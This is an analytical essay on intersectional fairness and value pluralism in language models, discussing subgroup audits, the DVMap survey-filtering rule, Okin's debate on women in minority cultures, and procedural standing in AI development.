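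A chatbot could guess these facts from what a user writes, but the guarantee applies to the people the system places in a group. If it often mistook Black women for white women, the users it recorded as Black women could be well served while many other Black women were not. Guessing religion or ethnicity would also mean profiling people who had chosen not to disclose it.

The groups don't have to be demographic, because the mathematics works for any trait the system can observe. In the experiment about the sky, two of the groups were personas who preferred direct or expressive writing. People may be more willing to state such a preference than their ethnicity, and it bears more directly on which answer they want. Halpern and colleagues' option of letting users choose among several versions of a model requires no personal details, but users would have to understand how the versions differ.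 With either approach, nobody could check whether Black women were getting worse answers than other users unless some users agreed to disclose their race and gender.

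## Does counting subgroups miss the point of intersectionality?

A developer who finds that Black women get worse answers than other users still won't know why. Crenshaw wanted to change how institutions treated Black women, and some critics think fairness researchers have turned her idea into a way of dividing up data. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, a review of how researchers have used the idea.

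### What 30 papers did with the idea

Ovalle and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", took 75 relevant results and kept the 30 that had appeared in AI venues, including *Gender Shades*. They compared each paper with six themes that the scholars Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality. Each theme had three or four questions, and a paper counted as addressing a theme if it answered at least one, even implicitly.

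| Theme | Example of what the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Combinations of social categories | 97% |
| Social inequality | The history or conditions behind an inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | A stated commitment to justice | 83% |
| Relationality | Relationships between groups or institutions | 60% |
| Social context | The researchers' own circumstances | 57% |
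| Social power | Any mention of power | 53% |

The first figure is high because a paper only had to consider combinations of attributes to qualify, and every subgroup comparison does that. Mentioning power was enough to qualify for the last theme, yet almost half of the papers did not mention it. Among the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% addressed power, compared with 25% of the other eight.

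Ovalle and colleagues write that most of the papers reduce intersectionality to subgroup fairness, but don't give a count. One of their examples is a paper that created its intersectional groups by joining two data columns, ethnicity and marital status. They also complain that Foulds and colleagues mention interlocking systems of power in their abstract but never discuss power again. This seems a little harsh, since Foulds and colleagues do consider how poverty and racism can lower a student's grades.

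The percentages are rough because they come from one search, three people independently assessed only 11 of the 30 papers, and many of the questions require interpretation. None of the papers measured whose opinions a language model reflects, so the review is evidence about fairness research in general.

### The argument from power

Critics define intersectionality as the study of how systems such as racism and sexism work together to produce inequality, and say its founders meant this knowledge to guide action. They argue that fairness researchers instead made it a property of a program's output, so that a program is fair if some measure is about equal for every combination of attributes. That measure shows what happened to each group, but not the laws, institutions and decisions that caused it. A developer can therefore equalise the measure without addressing the causes and still call the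 result intersectional fairness.

Programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend are a good example, and fairness researchers often test their methods on them. Suppose police stop people in one neighbourhood far more often than elsewhere, so more of its residents have arrest records. A program trained on those records could have the same error rate for every combination of race and gender and still lead judges to keep people in jail because of where the police had patrolled. Ovalle and colleagues object that the task itself supports an unjust system of punishment. Even someone who disagrees with them about prisons could accept that error rates can't settle whether a court should use such a program.

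Ovalle and colleagues also found that papers that did discuss power often attributed it to the program rather than to the people who built it. They prefer the approach of Kasy and Abebe, who ask who gets to choose an algorithm's goal. The same question applies to a language model. An audit can show that a model poorly matches the views of people over 65, but not whether the cause was the training text, the choice of raters or the company's instructions to them.

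The argument is weakest when it infers how people will use a metric from what the metric leaves out. A subgroup comparison doesn't explain an inequality, but an auditor or a campaigner can still look for the explanation.

### Numbers as evidence

Structural arguments often need subgroup numbers. The five Black women who sued General Motors relied on the fact that the company had hired no Black women before 1964, which a figure for all women would have hidden. Ovalle and colleagues classify *Gender Shades* as a study of intersecting subgroups rather than of intersectionality, but all three companies it tested made large improvements afterward. Ovalle and colleagues "do not reject subgroup fairness outright" and consider such comparisons helpful when they lead to questions about institutions.

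Lower error rates for darker-skinned women don't establish whether the police should use face analysis at all. Audits also cover only the comparisons someone chose to make. New York City's hiring audits, for example, cover sex and race but not disability.

A fairness metric also becomes less useful as evidence once a developer trains a system to improve it. When an outside auditor finds a gap between subgroups, people have a reason to ask what caused it. If the developer adjusts the system until the gap disappears, people lose that reason, although the cause may remain. For instance, a bank could equalise its loan approval rates for Black and white women without learning why its records had underestimated Black women's ability to repay.

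The critique shows that equal metrics can't achieve everything the phrase "intersectional fairness" suggests. This objection applies more to researchers who use the phrase for a training method than to auditors who publish a table of gaps between subgroups. An audit is meant only to report how a finished system behaves towards different people, and the critique doesn't show that audits fail to do this.

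### Dissent inside very small groups

Another objection is that dividing people more finely still treats each group as if it had one view. Safety raters of the same age group and ethnicity often disagreed with one another, and adding more attributes might not change that.

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about countries. Researchers often ask a model to answer "like a Japanese person", although people in Japan disagree about many things. Zhu and colleagues therefore described respondents to the World Values Survey by 11 attributes: country, gender, age, marital status, parenthood, income, employment, type of employer, education, religion and language. They used these profiles to train small models to predict answers to 16 questions, such as whether men make better political leaders than women.

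About 32.8% of the samples had the same profile as at least one other. If people with the same profile disagreed at all on a question, the researchers discarded all of that profile's answers to it. They describe this step as eliminating noise. It removed about 9.2% of the data and left 56,152 samples.

If both percentages refer to the same total, the researchers discarded about 28% of the answers they could check for disagreement (9.2 / 32.8). The other two-thirds of the original data came from profiles with only one respondent, so there were no other answers to compare. These single-respondent answers would make up about 74% of the data that remained after the discards. The training data is therefore "high-consensus" largely because most profiles contain one person.

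The rule is also hardest on the profiles with the most respondents. Suppose 80% of the people with a certain profile would answer yes to a question and 20% would answer no. The chance that a sample of them is unanimous depends on its size:

| Respondents with the profile | Chance that all give the same answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

If two groups are equally divided, a group with ten respondents would usually drop out of the training data, while a group with one respondent would always stay in. So surveying more people from a neglected subgroup could reduce what the model learns about it.

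Zhu and colleagues used the rule because they wanted the model to give one answer for each profile and rewarded it only when it was exactly right. Conflicting answers to the same prompt would have trained it toward different responses. In one comparison, a model trained under the rule was 47.9% accurate, against 46.5% for a version that kept divided profiles and used the majority's answer. Their largest model reached 48.6%, about the same as GPT-4o.

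But the researchers drew the test for new profiles from the same filtered data, so it contained no profile whose members were known to disagree. The results therefore can't show how well the model handles divided groups. They do suggest that it does worse on contested subjects, because accuracy was much lower on questions where answers were more evenly spread (a correlation of −0.86). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles describe social roles rather than individuals with their own experiences.

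The objection is strong against any system that learns a single answer for each subgroup, but weaker against an audit that compares full distributions of answers. If 70% of a subgroup supports a policy and 30% opposes it, the audit records both views, and a model that always answered "support" would be 30 points off. The objection would be strong again if the auditor reported only the subgroup's most common answer.

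### Women within minority cultures

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about who speaks for a minority. In the 1990s, some liberals argued that minority cultures needed special rights to survive, such as guaranteed political representation or exemptions from certain laws. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, objected that these liberals overlooked differences within each culture, above all between men and women.

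Okin pointed out that cultures pass on their way of life mainly at home, and that many minorities particularly want to control the laws on marriage, divorce and inheritance. These laws affect women's lives more than men's. Families can also restrict daughters in ways that courts don't see. Group rights may therefore strengthen the men who speak for the group. Okin wanted women, especially young women, to be fully represented whenever a group negotiates for such rights.

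*Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk by Okin, described a 73-year-old Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, had divorced her after 40 years. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims were furious that a court in a mostly Hindu country had interpreted their religious law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that overturned the decision. A single figure for Muslim opinion on that act would have hidden any difference between the views of the men it protected and the women it left without support.

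Okin's argument is therefore a reason to examine smaller groups, but she doesn't assume that those groups agree. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she notes that young women in France were divided over the headscarf. Some wore it as a positive statement of identity, while others felt that their families or leaders had imposed it on them.

In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, Spinner-Halev (2001) replies that Okin fails to distinguish oppressed groups from others. He thinks a state commits an injustice when it imposes reform on a group it oppresses, and that such reforms often harm the people they are meant to help. He would usually let Muslims in India keep or change their own family law, even though it discriminates against women. He thinks the state should also help the community make its own decisions and improve the position of women throughout society. He admits this is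 worse than protecting each woman's rights directly and might not lead to equality.

Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, adds that a community under constant outside pressure tends to close ranks. He also considers "woman" too simple a category, because some societies treat young women as inferior but revere older ones. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thinks choosing younger women as representatives sounds a little like "divide and rule". Okin answers that she wants to hear from feminists inside these communities. She argues that older women are less likely to seek change, partly because their standing depends on having followed the rules and taught them to their children.

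None of these critics denies that members of a group can disagree. They mainly dispute whether outsiders may act on that disagreement, and separate survey figures for young women can't settle that or show how to interpret the answers. If most older women in a community say that they accept their husbands' authority, Okin would ask whether they ever had a real chance to question it, while Parekh warns that dismissing their answers would be patronising. An auditor who only compares a model's answers with survey answers can leave the question of interpretation open, but a developer has to address it when deciding what the model should tell a young woman who asks about divorce.

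### Values or individuals instead of groups

If people with the same 11 attributes still disagree, a developer could ignore their attributes and find out what they value. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) does this by modeling the values, rights and duties involved in a decision, partly because averages can miss variation within a group. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), which also steers models by values, describes a related method, Moral Graph Elicitation. Researchers use a language model to help interview people about what matters to them in a particular situation, then combine the results into a goal that the participants endorse.

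Suppose two women of the same age, ethnicity and religion each ask a chatbot whether to take a job abroad while their fathers are ill. One puts family duty first and the other independence. A chatbot given only their demographics would have to guess or give them the same advice. If the women instead answered questions about their values, the chatbot could help each think through her own priorities, and neither would have to reveal her religion. People's past ratings also usually predict their judgements better than demographics do.

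However, categories based on values can hide disagreement just as demographic categories can. Someone still has to choose the list of values, and people who select the same item may mean different things by it. For example, two people who value "family" could disagree about whether it requires caring for a parent or obeying one.

Grouping people only by their values also can't reveal a harm that falls on them because of their social group. Suppose 100 users all value honesty and ask a chatbot for blunt comments on their job applications. Ninety are white, and 81 of them get useful comments. The other ten are Black women, and only two of them do. An auditor who grouped people by their values would report that the chatbot helped 83% of users who value honesty. Only a comparison by race and gender would show that it helped 90% of the white users and 20% of the Black women.

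Looking at individuals has the same drawback. One Black woman who gets poor comments can't tell whether she was unlucky or whether the chatbot treats Black women worse. Similarly, Spinner-Halev argues that we can't recognise when a state singles out one group for oppression if our political theory considers only the state and the individual citizen, because the group's members suffer discrimination as members of that group.

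The objection is therefore a good reason for developers not to guess what people want from their identity, but little reason for auditors to stop checking whether some groups are treated worse than others. A developer could ask users about their values and tailor answers accordingly, while an auditor could compare the quality of those answers across subgroups of volunteers who had disclosed their race and gender.

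### A say in the decisions

A model could represent every group's opinions accurately even if none of those groups had any influence over it. *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility* (Engelmann and Movva, 2025) distinguishes behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values a model expresses in conversation, from procedural pluralism, which concerns how people develop the model. The paper argues that both involve contested assumptions, and that researchers should explain why pluralism matters for a particular use before choosing between them.

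Most audits of values measure behaviour. For example, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues) used 60 questions and a representative sample of 1,209 Americans to measure how fully eight models' answers covered the range of people's viewpoints. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a maximum of 1. A score of 1 would greatly help readers who never see their own view in an answer, but it wouldn't give them any power to change the model or to object to how a school or an employer used it.

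Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this missing power "procedural standing". People have it when they can influence, challenge or reverse decisions about a system, rather than only supply data to it. His example is a two-year project he helped run to train an image generator to depict more inclusive public spaces. Thirty community organisations took part. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort, and the project collected 37,710 comparisons between images.

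The training method required a winner for each pair of images, so the researchers used majority votes. People preferred the new model's images more often than the original model's, but in many comparisons they had no preference. Mushkani points out that a neutral answer could mean the images were equally good, that they didn't show enough to judge, or that the right choice depended on who would use the space. A majority vote loses these distinctions. Participants had shaped the criteria, and the model improved, but the training method still determined what counted as an answer. He offers the case as an illustration rather than proof, since it comes from his own earlier research.

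People can also be consulted without gaining real authority. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that projects presented as collective can still lack democratic legitimacy. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends wider participation but concedes that it can't replace broader social change.

A fair procedure doesn't guarantee good treatment either. If all of a chatbot's users voted on its rules, Black women over 50 would be a small minority and could lose every vote. Okin's question about who speaks for a group also applies, because a company that consulted community leaders might hear mostly from older men. Someone would still have to test the finished model on the people who lost the vote or never took part.

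Audits of behaviour aren't designed to measure consent, so this objection counts against them only when a developer presents a good score as proof that a model is legitimate. An auditor who also wanted to examine the procedure could report who chose the questions and categories, whether the people affected could reject them, and what the developer did with complaints. Mushkani proposes a framework for documenting such facts throughout a system's life, but he presents it as a guide to collecting evidence, not a validated way to score developers.
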